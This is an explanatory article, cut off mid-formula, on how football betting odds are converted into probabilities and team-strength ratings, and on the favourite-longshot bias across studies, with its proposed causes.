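# Biases in betting odds as a measure of team strength in football

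## How odds are turned into probabilities and read as team strength

Betting odds are the prices at which bookmakers accept bets on the result of a sporting event. In football (here always association football), the traditional market is 1X2, in which customers bet on a home win (1), a draw (X) or an away win (2). A bookmaker who misjudges the chances loses money, so the odds contain a forecast of the match, and Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, report a wide consensus that this forecast is powerful. Some researchers also use the odds to measure team strength. This requires converting the odds to probabilities and then converting the probabilities of single matches to team strength, and either step can introduce a systematic error, or bias.

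### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total that a bookmaker pays on a winning stake of 1, including the stake. At odds of 1.50, a winning bet of 1 returns 1.50, a profit of 0.50. A losing bet returns nothing, so a bet at odds D that wins with probability p has an average return, or expected payout, of pD. Fair odds would be 1/p, which makes the expected payout 1, but bookmakers offer less. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, a lecture from University College Dublin, writes the odds as D = (1 − m)/p, where m is the margin, the share of the stake that the bookmaker expects to keep.

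That is one equation with two unknowns. Odds of 7.00 fit a 14.3% chance sold without any margin, and they fit a 13% chance sold at a margin of 9% just as well. To separate the two, a reader needs the other prices on the same match, the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, and an assumption. Take a match with these odds:

| Outcome | Decimal odds | Inverse odds | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
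| Home win | 1.50 | 0.667 | 63.6% |
| Draw | 4.20 | 0.238 | 22.7% |
| Away win | 7.00 | 0.143 | 13.6% |
| Sum | | 1.048 | 100% (rounded) |

The inverse odds sum to 1.048. Bookmakers call this sum the overround, and its excess over 1 reflects their margin. Dividing each inverse by the overround gives the normalised probabilities in the last column. Dividing 1 by the overround gives the expected payout, 0.955, so bettors lose 4.5% of their stakes on average. This loss rate is slightly below the overround's excess over 1, which is 4.8%. The two are close when margins are small. Whelan notes that the margin is 9% at an overround of 1.10.

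The conversion assumes that every bet on the match has the same expected payout. In the example, 0.636 × 1.50, 0.227 × 4.20 and 0.136 × 7.00 all come to about 0.955. *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) presents this as a system of four equations. For each of the three outcomes, probability times odds equals the common payout, and the fourth equation requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Together they determine the three probabilities and the payout.

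The odds alone cannot confirm the assumption. Suppose the true probabilities were 65%, 22.5% and 12.5%. The same odds would then have expected payouts of 0.975, 0.945 and 0.875, and normalisation would still return 63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6%, which is too low for the favourite and too high for the outsider. The favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to lose more on average than bets on likely ones, produces errors in this direction. Sources differ on how much this matters. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) treats normalised probabilities as accurate and unbiased, with a basketball championship as its example. Whelan warns his students that the assumption fails in many betting markets. Wunderlich and Memmert accept normalisation as a simplification because the average overround in their football data was only 1.064.

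The size of the overround limits how wrong the normalised probabilities can be. If no bet on the example match is profitable on average, no outcome's probability can exceed its inverse odds, so the probability of a home win must lie between 61.9% and 66.7% and that of an away win between 9.5% and 14.3%. The normalised figure for the favourite is therefore wrong by at most about three percentage points. The outsider's figure of 13.6% could be wrong by about four points, which is nearly a third of the estimate. There are other ways to remove the margin; one, in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), lowers every outcome's inverse odds by the same number of standard errors.

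### Who sets the price

The size of the margin and the amount of information in the price depend on the bookmaker. Hegarty and Whelan distinguish soft from sharp bookmakers. Soft bookmakers, typically the old betting-shop firms and their websites, charge high margins, advertise heavily, and restrict customers who keep winning. Sharp bookmakers, such as Pinnacle, operate only online, charge low margins, profit from volume, and accept bets from professionals.

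Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, describes how a sharp bookmaker sets its odds. It opens with a price from its own model and accepts only fairly small bets at first. It tracks each customer's record and moves the odds quickly if customers with good records bet heavily on one side. As the odds settle, it raises the betting limits. Through its small early losses to informed bettors, the bookmaker in effect pays for their information. Soft bookmakers often copy or buy the resulting prices.

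*New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares the odds of Ladbrokes, a soft British bookmaker, with those of SBOBet, a sharp Asian one, for 2,132 matches in six leagues in the 2012/13 season. It uses the odds at eight moments in the last day before kick-off. Ladbrokes changed its odds 0.8 times per match on average, and SBOBet 5.4 times. The overround stayed at 1.077 at Ladbrokes but fell from 1.073 to 1.064 at SBOBet. When Ladbrokes changed its odds, it closed about half of the gap to SBOBet's previous price, while SBOBet's changes showed no dependence on Ladbrokes. The comparison covers only one bookmaker of each kind in one season, but if other soft bookmakers behave like Ladbrokes, an average over twenty bookmakers contains far fewer than twenty independent estimates.

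A betting exchange matches customers who want opposite sides of a bet and charges a commission, so it takes no position of its own. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) compares exchange and bookmaker odds for England v Serbia in November 2025. The effective margin was 1.6% on the Betfair exchange, with a commission of about 2% on winnings, and ranged from 4.7% to 8.5% at bookmakers. Odds on England, the favourite, were much the same in both places, but odds on Serbia were about 13.7 on the exchange after commission and about 10.25 at the average bookmaker. In this match, the bookmakers therefore built more of their margin into the odds on Serbia than into those on England.

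Whelan (2026) explains in *The Book Balancing Myth* that a bet keeps the odds at which the customer placed it. The quoted odds keep moving until kick-off, and the last ones are called the closing odds. Closing odds forecast results slightly better than earlier odds. In the comparison of Ladbrokes and SBOBet, pseudo-R², a measure of fit to the results (higher is better), rose over the last day from 0.1072 to 0.1092 at Ladbrokes and from 0.1087 to 0.1123 at SBOBet. In *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, Whelan (2026) found the same gradual gain in 1,120 Premier League matches and judged that most of the useful information is available a day or two before the match. Part of the late gain comes from news specific to that match, such as an injured striker, which improves the forecast but makes the odds a worse measure of the team's usual strength.

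### The football-data.co.uk archive

Much of the research on football odds uses one free source, football-data.co.uk, which the betting author Joseph Buchdahl maintains. Its files list results, match statistics, the odds of named bookmakers, and the average and highest odds across the market. According to the site's *Notes for Football Data*, Buchdahl collects odds on Friday afternoons for weekend matches and on Tuesday afternoons for midweek ones, and the files hold closing odds in separate columns. Two studies that use this archive may therefore have used odds from different days.

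Whelan assembled 221,738 results from the archive, covering 11 European countries since 1993. Of these, 151,254, from 2005 onwards, come with average odds. Hegarty and Whelan used average closing odds for 84,230 matches from 22 leagues between 2011/12 and 2021/22. They avoided the highest odds because bookmakers sometimes post a generous price to attract customers, and such a price does not estimate the probability of a result. The group of bookmakers behind the averages also changed in 2019/20, when the archive switched from one odds-comparison site to another. Wunderlich and Memmert took their nearly 14,500 league matches from the same archive. Studies of European football odds therefore often use the same matches, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

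### Checking probabilities against results

Probabilities are calibrated if outcomes happen as often as predicted. If the odds give the away team a 13.6% chance of winning in each of 1,000 matches, about 136 away wins should occur; if only 125 do, the odds overstate the away teams' chances. Whelan sorts bets into 20 groups by normalised probability and plots the share that won in each. Perfect calibration would put every group on a 45-degree line. The result depends on whose odds are tested. The average odds in Whelan's data depart from the line, whereas the newsletter post *A view from the Pinnacle* describes Pinnacle's closing odds as well calibrated.

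Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who gives every match in a league the league's long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins is calibrated, but these forecasts contain no information about the individual teams. Scoring each forecast separately exposes this weakness. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, defines the two scores that matter most here, and for both a lower value is better.

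Log-loss, which Wheatcroft calls the ignorance score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the example match scores 0.65 if the home team wins and 2.87 if the away team does. A forecast of one third for each outcome would score 1.58 whatever happened. Some studies use natural logarithms, which make all these figures about 30% smaller. The Brier score counts the outcome that occurred as 1 and the other two as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. The example match scores (0.636 − 1)² + 0.227² + 0.136² = 0.20 after a home win and 1.20 after an away win.

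Both scores are proper, which means that the true probabilities achieve the best score on average. A single result cannot show which of two forecasts was right. Wheatcroft compares a forecast of a certain home win with one of a 90% chance of a home win and a 10% chance of a draw. If the home team wins, the first forecast gets the better score. If the second forecast was correct, however, a draw will eventually occur in such matches, and the first forecast's log-loss will then be infinite. Two proper scores can also rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently, so a small lead on one of them is not decisive.

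### From match probabilities to team strength

Team strength is a team's underlying ability to win matches. Nobody can observe it, even after a match, because the result is only one of those that were possible (Garnica-Caparrós, Memmert and Wunderlich, 2022, *Artificial data in sports forecasting*). Researchers therefore judge an estimate of strength by turning it into forecasts and scoring those. Strength also differs from performance and success, because a strong team may play badly and a team may win despite playing badly. Wunderlich (2025) separates the three and proposes using odds to control for strength.

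The usual estimate is a rating, and the best-known rating is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess in 1960. If teams A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. After the match A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual result and K sets how fast ratings react. Whelan found that K = 27 forecast best in the football archive. A team rated 1600 that meets one rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.64. If it wins, it gains 27 × 0.36, or about 10 points; if it loses, it drops about 17, and a draw costs it about 4.

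The strengths of the two teams, the venue and the circumstances of the day determine the probabilities of the three results. A bookmaker estimates those probabilities, adds a margin and quotes odds. Reading strength from odds means working through these steps backwards, which Wunderlich and Memmert describe as a reversal of the forecasting process. In the example match, the home team's expected result is 0.636 + 0.227/2 = 0.75. Solving Elo's formula for the rating gap gives 191 points. Wunderlich and Memmert allow 80 points for home advantage, and subtracting these leaves the home team about 111 points stronger.

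Each step back from odds to team strength requires an assumption. If the true probabilities were the 65%, 22.5% and 12.5% supposed earlier, the first gap would be 203 points instead of 191. If the away team was resting its best players, part of the 111 points reflects that day's lineup rather than either team's usual strength. The calculation gives only the gap between two teams, so placing a whole league on one scale takes many matches. Team strength can also be worked out from tournament odds. The bookmaker part of *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) removes a median margin of 17.3% from 19 bookmakers' odds on the champion, then searches for the team abilities that reproduce the resulting probabilities in 100,000 simulated tournaments.

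When odds are used to measure team strength, the source of an error matters as much as its size. If outcomes with a normalised probability of 13.6% actually happen 12.5% of the time, whichever teams are playing, a conversion table built from enough past results can correct this and similar errors at other prices. Even without the correction, the teams stay in roughly the right order but too close together, because favourites look slightly weaker than they are and outsiders slightly stronger. A conversion table based only on probability fails if bookmakers shorten the odds on one popular club, so that its 50% should be 47% while 50% is correct for any other club, because the same entry would need two different corrections. This error shifts the club's rating in the same direction in every match, so a larger sample does not average it out. If the odds overrate all home teams equally, the error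 distorts every match, but most of it cancels over a full season in a league where each pair of teams meets once at each ground.

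## The favourite-longshot bias in football odds

### From the racetrack to football

Research on the favourite-longshot bias goes back to horse racing. *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) examined races with pari-mutuel betting, in which the track pools all the stakes on a race, keeps a percentage and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. A horse's odds depend only on its share of the money, so they reflect the bettors' collective opinion of its chances.

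Griffith compared the odds with the results of races run in 1947, weighting the data to represent 1,386 races. He grouped horses with similar odds and multiplied the number of winners in each group by the odds. If the odds are right, this product should equal the number of horses in the group, after allowing for the track's share (about 13%) and the rounding of payouts. The product was too large at short odds, because these horses won more often than the betting implied, and too small at long odds. The error changed sign at a winning probability of about 0.16, and at 0.18 in a repeat with the races of August 1934. The errors were modest, and Griffith concluded first that the odds reflected the horses' chances correctly on average, and then that they were biased in this way.

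Football bookmakers quote fixed odds and can build a larger margin into one outcome of a match than into another, whereas a racetrack takes the same percentage from every horse. Bets on longshots, the outcomes with long odds and a low probability, can therefore lose more even if everyone judges the chances correctly. Cain, Law and Peel (2000), in *The Favourite-Longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in UK Football betting*, studied 2,855 matches from the 1991/92 season and found the same bias as in horse racing, in odds on both match results and exact scores. Some betting rules appeared profitable. Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher (2020), in *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets*, list the profitable strategy as betting on heavy favourites.

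However, the bias requires only that bets on favourites lose less money than bets on longshots, not that they make a profit. In the larger samples that followed, bets on favourites usually still lost a little.

### The size of the bias in 1X2 odds

Hegarty and Whelan measured the bias in the average closing odds of their 84,230 matches. Each match had three possible bets, making 252,690 in total. They sorted the bets by normalised probability, split them into ten groups of equal size and calculated the average loss in each group as a percentage of the stake. The group with the least likely outcomes, which had an average probability of 14%, lost 17%. The loss was 9.4% in the group with an average probability of 26%, 6.1% in the group with an average of 48%, and 2% in the group with the most likely outcomes, which had an average of 63%.

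These payouts also give a rough estimate of the error in the probabilities. The overround in this sample implies an average payout of 0.935. Bets that return 0.83 must therefore win about 11% less often than their normalised probability implies, so outcomes priced at 14% happened about 12.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, outcomes priced at 63% happened about 66% of the time. The error for favourites is larger in percentage points than the error for longshots, but much smaller relative to the probability itself.

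Hegarty and Whelan ran a regression that allows for differences between leagues and seasons, because longshots might be more common in those with high margins, which could make a comparison of raw averages misleading. The bias remained, with the fifth tenth paying back about 9 percentage points more than the lowest tenth, and the highest about 13 points more. Bets on away teams did no worse than bets on home teams of the same probability, so an error about home advantage does not explain the pattern.

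Most of the rise occurs between the lowest tenth and the fifth. Payouts are almost level from the fifth to the ninth, then rise another 3 to 4 points in the highest tenth. The bias therefore affects estimates of team strength from odds most in unequal matches, such as a league's champion against its weakest club, and has little effect on the estimated gap between two mid-table teams.

Whelan's 2026 update extends the period to 2005–2025, covering 151,254 matches and about 454,000 bets. He sorted the bets into 20 groups, once by odds and once by normalised probability, and found lower average payouts on longshots both ways. The loss rate rises faster and faster as the probability falls. The sample includes the seasons that Hegarty and Whelan used, so it is only partly an independent test of their result.

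The same caution applies to two other large studies. Angelini and De Angelis (2019), in *Efficiency of Online Football Betting Markets*, found the bias in a smaller sample of the same type, covering seasons between 2006 and 2017. They also regressed results on the probabilities from the odds. If those probabilities were right, each extra percentage point of probability would bring one extra percentage point of wins, giving a slope of 1. They rejected a slope of 1, as Hegarty and Whelan later did with their own data.

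Buhagiar, Cortis and Newall (2018), in *Why do some soccer bettors lose more money than others?*, analysed 163,992 odds from 41,003 matches in ten European leagues between 2005/06 and 2016/17. Three quarters of the odds were 1X2 odds, and the rest were on a match having more than 2.5 goals. The authors divided the bets into 20 ranges of normalised probability, and the table shows seven of them.

| Normalised probability | Number of odds | Average loss | Brier score |
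|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 9,126 | 26.2% | 0.081 |
| 15% to 20% | 8,726 | 13.8% | 0.137 |
| 20% to 25% | 13,125 | 11.4% | 0.169 |
| 35% to 40% | 11,418 | 7.4% | 0.234 |
| 47.5% to 50% | 8,538 | 5.1% | 0.250 |
| 55% to 60% | 9,419 | 5.5% | 0.243 |
| 65% and above | 6,919 | 2.0% | 0.178 |

The loss of 26.2% in the lowest range is much larger than the 17% that Hegarty and Whelan found in their lowest tenth. Much of the difference probably comes from how the outcomes were grouped. Hegarty and Whelan's lowest tenth has an average probability of 14%, so it must include many outcomes above 15%, all of which Buhagiar and colleagues exclude from their lowest range. Because losses rise so steeply at the lowest probabilities, any single figure for the loss on longshots depends on the cutoff used to define a longshot.

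### Whether longshots are harder to forecast

Buhagiar and colleagues had expected bookmakers to forecast unlikely outcomes less accurately than likely ones, since past matches offer fewer examples of them. They tested this with a version of the Brier score that scores each outcome separately, as the squared difference between its probability and 1 if it happened, or 0 if it did not. Longshots had lower, and so apparently better, scores than favourites. They concluded that the odds were more accurate for longshots.

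This conclusion does not follow from the scores. When a probability p is exactly right, its expected score in this version is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70%. Perfectly accurate odds would therefore produce much the same pattern as the one in the table. Longshots have low scores mainly because they usually lose, so a forecast that gives them a low probability is usually close to the result.

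The paper illustrates this limitation with an example. An outcome with a forecast of 1% that happens 2% of the time has an expected score of 0.0197, while an outcome with a forecast of 90% that happens 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.05. The first forecast gets the better score even though it is wrong by a factor of two. The paper argues that the score is symmetric around 50%, so it should not by itself create a correlation between score and probability. That would hold if the probabilities were spread evenly on both sides of 50%, but almost four fifths of the odds in the sample imply a probability below 50%, where the expected score rises with the probability. The losses are better evidence here, and they show that the longshots' probabilities were the least accurate in proportion to their size.

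### What the bias does to normalised probabilities

Hegarty and Whelan worked out what happens to normalised probabilities when the bets on a match have different expected payouts. Let outcome i have the true probability p_i and the expected payout m_i. Its odds are then

D_i = m_i / p_i.

The favourite-longshot bias means that m_i rises with p_i. Normalisation replaces the separate payouts with a single payout M, which is 1 divided by the overround:

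M = 1 / (p_1/m_1 + p_2/m_2 + p_3/m_3).

The normalised probability of outcome i is M divided by its odds, which gives

q_i = M / D_i = (M / m_i) × p_i.

M is the harmonic mean of the three payouts, weighted by the true probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and highest payouts. The least likely outcome has the lowest payout, so its M/m_i is greater than 1 and its normalised probability is too high. For the most likely outcome, M/m_i is less than 1 and the normalised probability is too low. The normalised probability of the remaining outcome is too high if its payout is below M and too low if its payout is above M.

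In the example match, the supposed true probabilities of 65%, 22.5% and 12.5% gave expected payouts of 0.975, 0.945 and 0.875, and M is 0.955. Multiplying the away team's probability by 0.955/0.875, or 1.09, raises it from 12.5% to 13.6%. Multiplying the home team's by 0.98 lowers it from 65% to 63.6%. The draw's probability hardly changes, because its payout is close to M.

Normalised probabilities sum to 1, so overestimating one outcome of a match means underestimating at least one other. The probability at which overestimates give way to underestimates therefore depends partly on the number of possible outcomes. It was about 0.16 in Griffith's races, which had nine horses on average. In Hegarty and Whelan's football data, it lies between the groups of bets at 0.26 and 0.48, where bettors' losses fall to the level that the overround implies.

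### Why the overround understates the average loss

The same algebra has a consequence for bettors. Guides to betting recommend the overround as a way to calculate how much a customer will lose on average. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, show that this figure is too low when the bias is present. They approximate M by a simpler average,

M ≈ p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2 + p_3 m_3,

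in which each payout counts in proportion to the outcome's probability. The favourite's relatively generous payout therefore counts most. A customer who places equal stakes on all three outcomes gives the longshot's poor payout just as much weight as the favourite's, and so loses more than the overround implies.

In the example match, the probability-weighted average payout is 0.956, very close to the M of 0.955, while the simple average of the three payouts is 0.932. The overround thus implies a loss of 4.5%, but equal stakes on every outcome lose 6.8%. The overround gives the correct loss for a customer who divides the stake in proportion to the normalised probabilities, because that customer gets back exactly 0.955 of the stake whatever the result. Hegarty and Whelan consider equal stakes a more realistic baseline, and cite evidence from American sports that customers place roughly equal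 numbers of bets at high and low probabilities.

The approximation is accurate enough for real odds. Its estimated effect on the expected loss is less than 0.2 percentage points, based on the spread of payouts in the paper's football data, and the average effect in the paper's simulations is about half that. The gap to be explained is several times larger. Across the 84,230 matches, the overround implied an average loss of 6.5%, but equal stakes on every outcome lost 7.8%.

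### Whether the bias has shrunk

Competition has cut bookmakers' margins. Winkelmann and colleagues found that the average overround in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain fell from more than 1.10 in 2005/06 to about 1.05 in the years before 2019. A smaller margin leaves less room for the margin to differ between outcomes, so the bias might be expected to shrink too.

Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Profiting from arbitrage and odds biases of the European football gambling market*, simulated bets at average odds in the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2005/06 to 2011/12. Bets on strong favourites roughly broke even, and losses grew as the bets moved towards longshots. The German league was an exception, as it was for Buhagiar and colleagues, who found no significant relation between probability and loss there. Bets on outcomes with a probability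 below 10% returned −55%, −64%, −68%, −33%, −83%, +20% and −19% of the stakes in the seven successive seasons. Constantinou and Fenton read the last two figures as a sign that the bias was diminishing, and suggested falling margins as a possible cause.

Yearly returns on such rare outcomes vary too much to establish a trend. At odds of 12, one extra win per 100 bets raises the return by 12 percentage points. The authors attribute the 2010/11 profit to an unusual number of surprising results in the Premier League.

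Hegarty and Whelan's data begin in 2011/12, where that study ends, and allow a steadier comparison. One sign of the bias, calculated from every match, is the gap between the actual loss on equal stakes and the loss implied by the overround. The actual loss was higher in all eleven seasons. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points in 2019/20 to 2.1 points in 2017/18, and averaged about 1.35 points in both the first five seasons and the last five. Over the same period bookmakers' margins shrank, with the loss implied by the overround falling from 7.5% to 5.6%, but these figures show no decline in the difference between longshots and favourites.

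### Studies that found no bias or the reverse

The evidence from English football before the online era is less uniform. *The value of statistical forecasts in the UK Association Football betting market* (Dixon and Pope, 2004) found the reverse bias in 6,629 matches from 1993/94 to 1995/96, with bets on favourites returning less than bets on longshots. Kuypers (2000) found no bias in 3,382 matches from the first two of those seasons. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) also found none in nearly 10,000 matches played between 1998 and 2003.

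Deschamps and Gergaud (2007) is often cited as a second case of the reverse bias in England, from 2002 to 2006. Winkelmann and colleagues cite it this way and list betting on heavy underdogs as the profitable strategy in its data. However, Buhagiar and colleagues, who date the article to 2012, place it among the studies in which longshots lost more than average. Because later researchers read the article in opposite ways, it is weaker evidence of a general reversal than Dixon and Pope's result.

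Small samples explain some of the disagreement. In Hegarty and Whelan's regression, the payout of the lowest tenth has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a comparable estimate from a single season of 2,855 matches would have a standard error of about 8 points, nearly as large as the longshots' shortfall of about 10 points. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams (2020), in *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines*, found no general bias for match results in two recent Premier League seasons. Two seasons contain 760 matches, for which the standard error would be about 16 points, so a bias of the usual size could easily go unnoticed.

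Dixon and Pope's result is harder to dismiss in this way. In a sample of their size, the difference between the highest and lowest tenths would have a standard error of about 6 points. If favourites had paid back 13 points more than longshots in the mid-1990s, as they did after 2011, the estimate would have had to be off by more than two standard errors to show a reversal. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different odds and methods, but it makes it more likely that prices in those years really followed a different pattern.

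Studies of the 1990s relied on a few British bookmakers, and margins of 10% to 12% were still normal at the end of that decade. The later studies average the odds of about 40 online bookmakers. But the change of period cannot fully explain the different findings, because Cain and colleagues found the usual bias in British odds only two seasons before Dixon and Pope's sample begins.

Results from betting exchanges also conflict. Angelini and others (2022), cited in *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026), found signs of the reverse bias in exchange odds. Franke (2020), cited by Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher, found that betting on heavy favourites was profitable, but only on exchanges, which points towards the usual bias. A correction estimated from bookmakers' average odds may therefore be wrong for exchange odds, or for the odds of a single firm.

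Some disagreements come from how studies define favourites and longshots. Constantinou and Fenton point out that Graham and Stott (2008) treated all home wins as favourites and all away wins as longshots. Away teams are outsiders more often than not, but they are the favourites in many matches, so this comparison mixes the favourite-longshot bias with any bias for or against home teams.

### The number of outcomes and the range of odds

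Newall and Cortis (2021), in *Are sports bettors biased toward longshots, favorites, or both?*, reviewed research across sports and proposed an explanation for why some studies find a bias toward longshots and others a bias toward favourites. In markets with two outcomes, the favourite has a probability above 50%, and studies often find that favourites are the worse bets, with baseball a well-known example. In markets with many outcomes, even the favourite usually has a probability below 50%, and longshots tend to be the worse bets. Newall and Cortis suggest that the average bettor overvalues both very likely and very unlikely outcomes. Each market covers only part of the range of odds, so a single study finds at most one of the two biases.

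The idea fits the results for exact scores. A match has many possible scores, each unlikely, and Reade and colleagues found a significant favourite-longshot bias in the odds on exact scores. The odds on match results in the same two seasons did not generally show this bias.

This explanation fits 1X2 odds less well, which range from outsiders below 10% to favourites above 80%. If bettors also overvalued very likely outcomes, and bookmakers priced accordingly, bettors' losses should start to rise again somewhere above 50%. In the data of Buhagiar and colleagues, losses fluctuate between about 4% and 6% for outcomes with probabilities of 50% to 65%, then fall to 2.0% for the strongest favourites. In Hegarty and Whelan's data, the tenth of bets with the highest probabilities also has the best return.

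The number of possible outcomes does not determine the direction of the bias either. A tennis match has only two, yet in 58,112 professional matches Hegarty and Whelan found a stronger favourite-longshot bias than in football: the tenth of bets with the longest odds lost 23%, and the tenth with the shortest odds lost 3%. Whelan found the usual bias in American bookmakers' odds on the winners of ice hockey and American football games, but none in basketball or baseball. Within football, the bias also depends on the type of bet, since Asian handicap odds on the same matches show none. The direction and size of the bias therefore have to be measured separately for each market.

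## Why longshots are priced worse than favourites

At a racetrack, the bettors' money sets the odds, so economists first looked to bettors for the cause of the favourite-longshot bias. Football bookmakers set their own odds, so explaining the bias in football also means explaining why bookmakers offer poor odds on longshots and why their rivals do not win customers by offering better ones.

### Bettors who like risk or misjudge small chances

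*The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) reports that, on average, a racetrack bet at even money (decimal odds of 2) returns 85 cents per dollar, and a bet at 30/1 (decimal odds of 31) returns 63 cents. This means a horse at 30/1 wins about 2.0% of the time. Economists such as Weitzman (1965) assumed that bettors know this and accept the worse return because they enjoy the chance of a large prize. Later researchers have preferred to assume that bettors overestimate a longshot's chance of winning. A bettor who thinks the horse has a 2.7% chance expects about 85 cents back per dollar, the same as from the even-money bet. In both explanations, bettors put extra money on longshots, so the pool pays less when they win.

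Both accounts can fit the odds on the winner, so those odds alone cannot show which is right. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, therefore tested whether models that explain bets on the winner also explain more complicated racing bets: the exacta (the first two horses in order), the quinella (the first two in either order) and the trifecta (the first three in order). Bettors who like risk care only about the overall chance and the payout, so a bet with a 2% chance should return the same whether it needs one horse to win or two to finish in order. But if bettors misjudge probabilities, they may misjudge each step separately, such as a 20% chance that one horse wins and a 10% chance that another then comes second. Multiplying two moderate errors gives a different price from a single error about a 2% chance. The evidence favoured misjudgement, which is consistent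 with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people give small probabilities too much weight.

That result concerns racetrack pools and does not carry over directly to fixed odds. If a football bookmaker offers poor odds on longshots in a competitive market, a rival can offer slightly better ones, take the customers and still make a profit. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, concludes that bettors' tastes and mistakes in such a market change how much they stake but not the odds, provided that bookmakers do not mind risk. Tastes and mistakes can still move the odds where competition is weak, or where bookmakers dislike risk and adjust their odds to the stakes. Even people who do not enjoy risk can make losing bets if they trust their own overly optimistic estimates.

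Betting exchanges allow a more direct test for football, because customers bet against one another and set the prices. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, took the last price before kick-off on the Betfair exchange for 200,622 matches and regressed the forecast errors on the probabilities implied by the prices. The fitted error is below 0.2 percentage points at every probability up to 95%, and the slope does not differ significantly from zero. Angelini and others (2022) found signs of a reverse bias on the same exchange, but they had only 1,004 matches.

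In betting during matches, however, customers who accepted offers on the least likely outcomes were losing about 70% of their stakes by 105 minutes after kick-off, or about the 87th minute of play. Whelan argues that if bettors always liked longshots, or always misjudged them, the effect would also have shown up before kick-off. He suggests that tension and haste distort judgement late in a match.

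### Evidence from individual accounts

Prices alone do not show who buys longshots, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) could follow individual buyers in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. They used 588 million trades on Polymarket, where customers trade tokens that pay one dollar if an event happens. The trades came from 2.48 million accounts, called wallets, between November 2022 and March 2026.

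Tokens bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The loss was 6.3% when each market counted equally. It became a gain of 4.1% when each group of related markets, such as those on the candidates in one election, counted equally. In sports, cheap tokens gained under both main methods, although neither gain differed significantly from zero. A general human tendency to overrate small chances should have appeared in sports too.

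Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also object to misjudgement as the cause because the largest gaps between prices and results were in the middle of the range. Tokens at about 35 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, and those at about 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. The gap never exceeded 0.53 points for tokens below 10 cents, where prospect theory predicts the strongest distortion. The low price of longshots weakens this objection. The average longshot token cost only 1.17 cents, so it could not be overpriced by more than 1.17 points, and an error of 0.23 points at that price is a fifth of the stake.

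One test for a taste for risk ranked wallets each month by the share of their spending that went on cheap tokens, after allowing for differences in trading activity. The top tenth made 26.6% of the following month's longshot purchases, by value. Six months later, 30% of them were still in the top tenth, so some people do keep buying longshots. But they lost 22.0% on these purchases, close to the 20.3% that other wallets lost, and the paper finds no support here for a stable group of risk-lovers who bear the losses. Similar losses cannot rule out a taste for risk, though, because two people who buy the same token at the same price get the same return whatever their motives. The data do show that beginners' mistakes cannot be the whole cause, since even the most experienced fifth of wallets lost 21.6% on longshots.

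### Protection against insiders

In papers published between 1991 and 1993, the economist Hyun Song Shin attributed the bias to bookmakers' fear of insiders, customers who already know the result. Suppose ordinary customers stake 100 on a match in proportion to the true chances, and insiders always stake 1 on the outcome that will happen. An outcome with a 10% chance attracts 10 from ordinary customers. At fair odds, the insiders win 9 one time in ten, which costs the bookmaker 0.9 on average, or 9% of the ordinary stakes on that outcome. An outcome with a 60% chance attracts 60, and the insiders cost the bookmaker 0.4 on average, or 0.7% of the ordinary stakes. To recover these losses, the bookmaker needs a much larger margin on the longshot.

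Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, doubt that this applies to major football matches. Stable staff may know that a horse is much better than the public thinks, but the strength of football teams is largely public knowledge. They also examine the formula in Shin's 1991 paper for a contest with two outcomes, in which the favourite has probability p:

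favourite's odds / longshot's odds = √((1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.8, this ratio is 0.5, whereas the ratio of the fair odds, 1.25 and 5.00, is 0.25. Hegarty and Whelan note that the formula implies a much larger bias than football odds show.

In Shin's 1991 model, the bias against longshots does not depend on the share of customers who are insiders. A single bookmaker faces ordinary bettors who know nothing, so their estimates of any team's chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share z of customers are insiders, the most profitable odds on an outcome with probability p are √((1 − z)/p). More insiders lower the odds on favourites and longshots by the same proportion, and the bias remains even when z is zero. It comes from the ordinary bettors' disagreement and the bookmaker's monopoly. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (Whelan, 2023) also identifies disagreement among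 uninformed bettors as a cause in a more general version of the model. In Shin's later papers, which supply a widely used formula for converting odds into probabilities, the size of the bias depends on the share of insiders.

### Bookmakers' dislike of risk

Whelan's competitive model needs no insiders. At competitive odds every bet earns the bookmaker the same average profit, but the variance of the profit on a stake of 1 is

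(1 − m)² × (1/p − 1),

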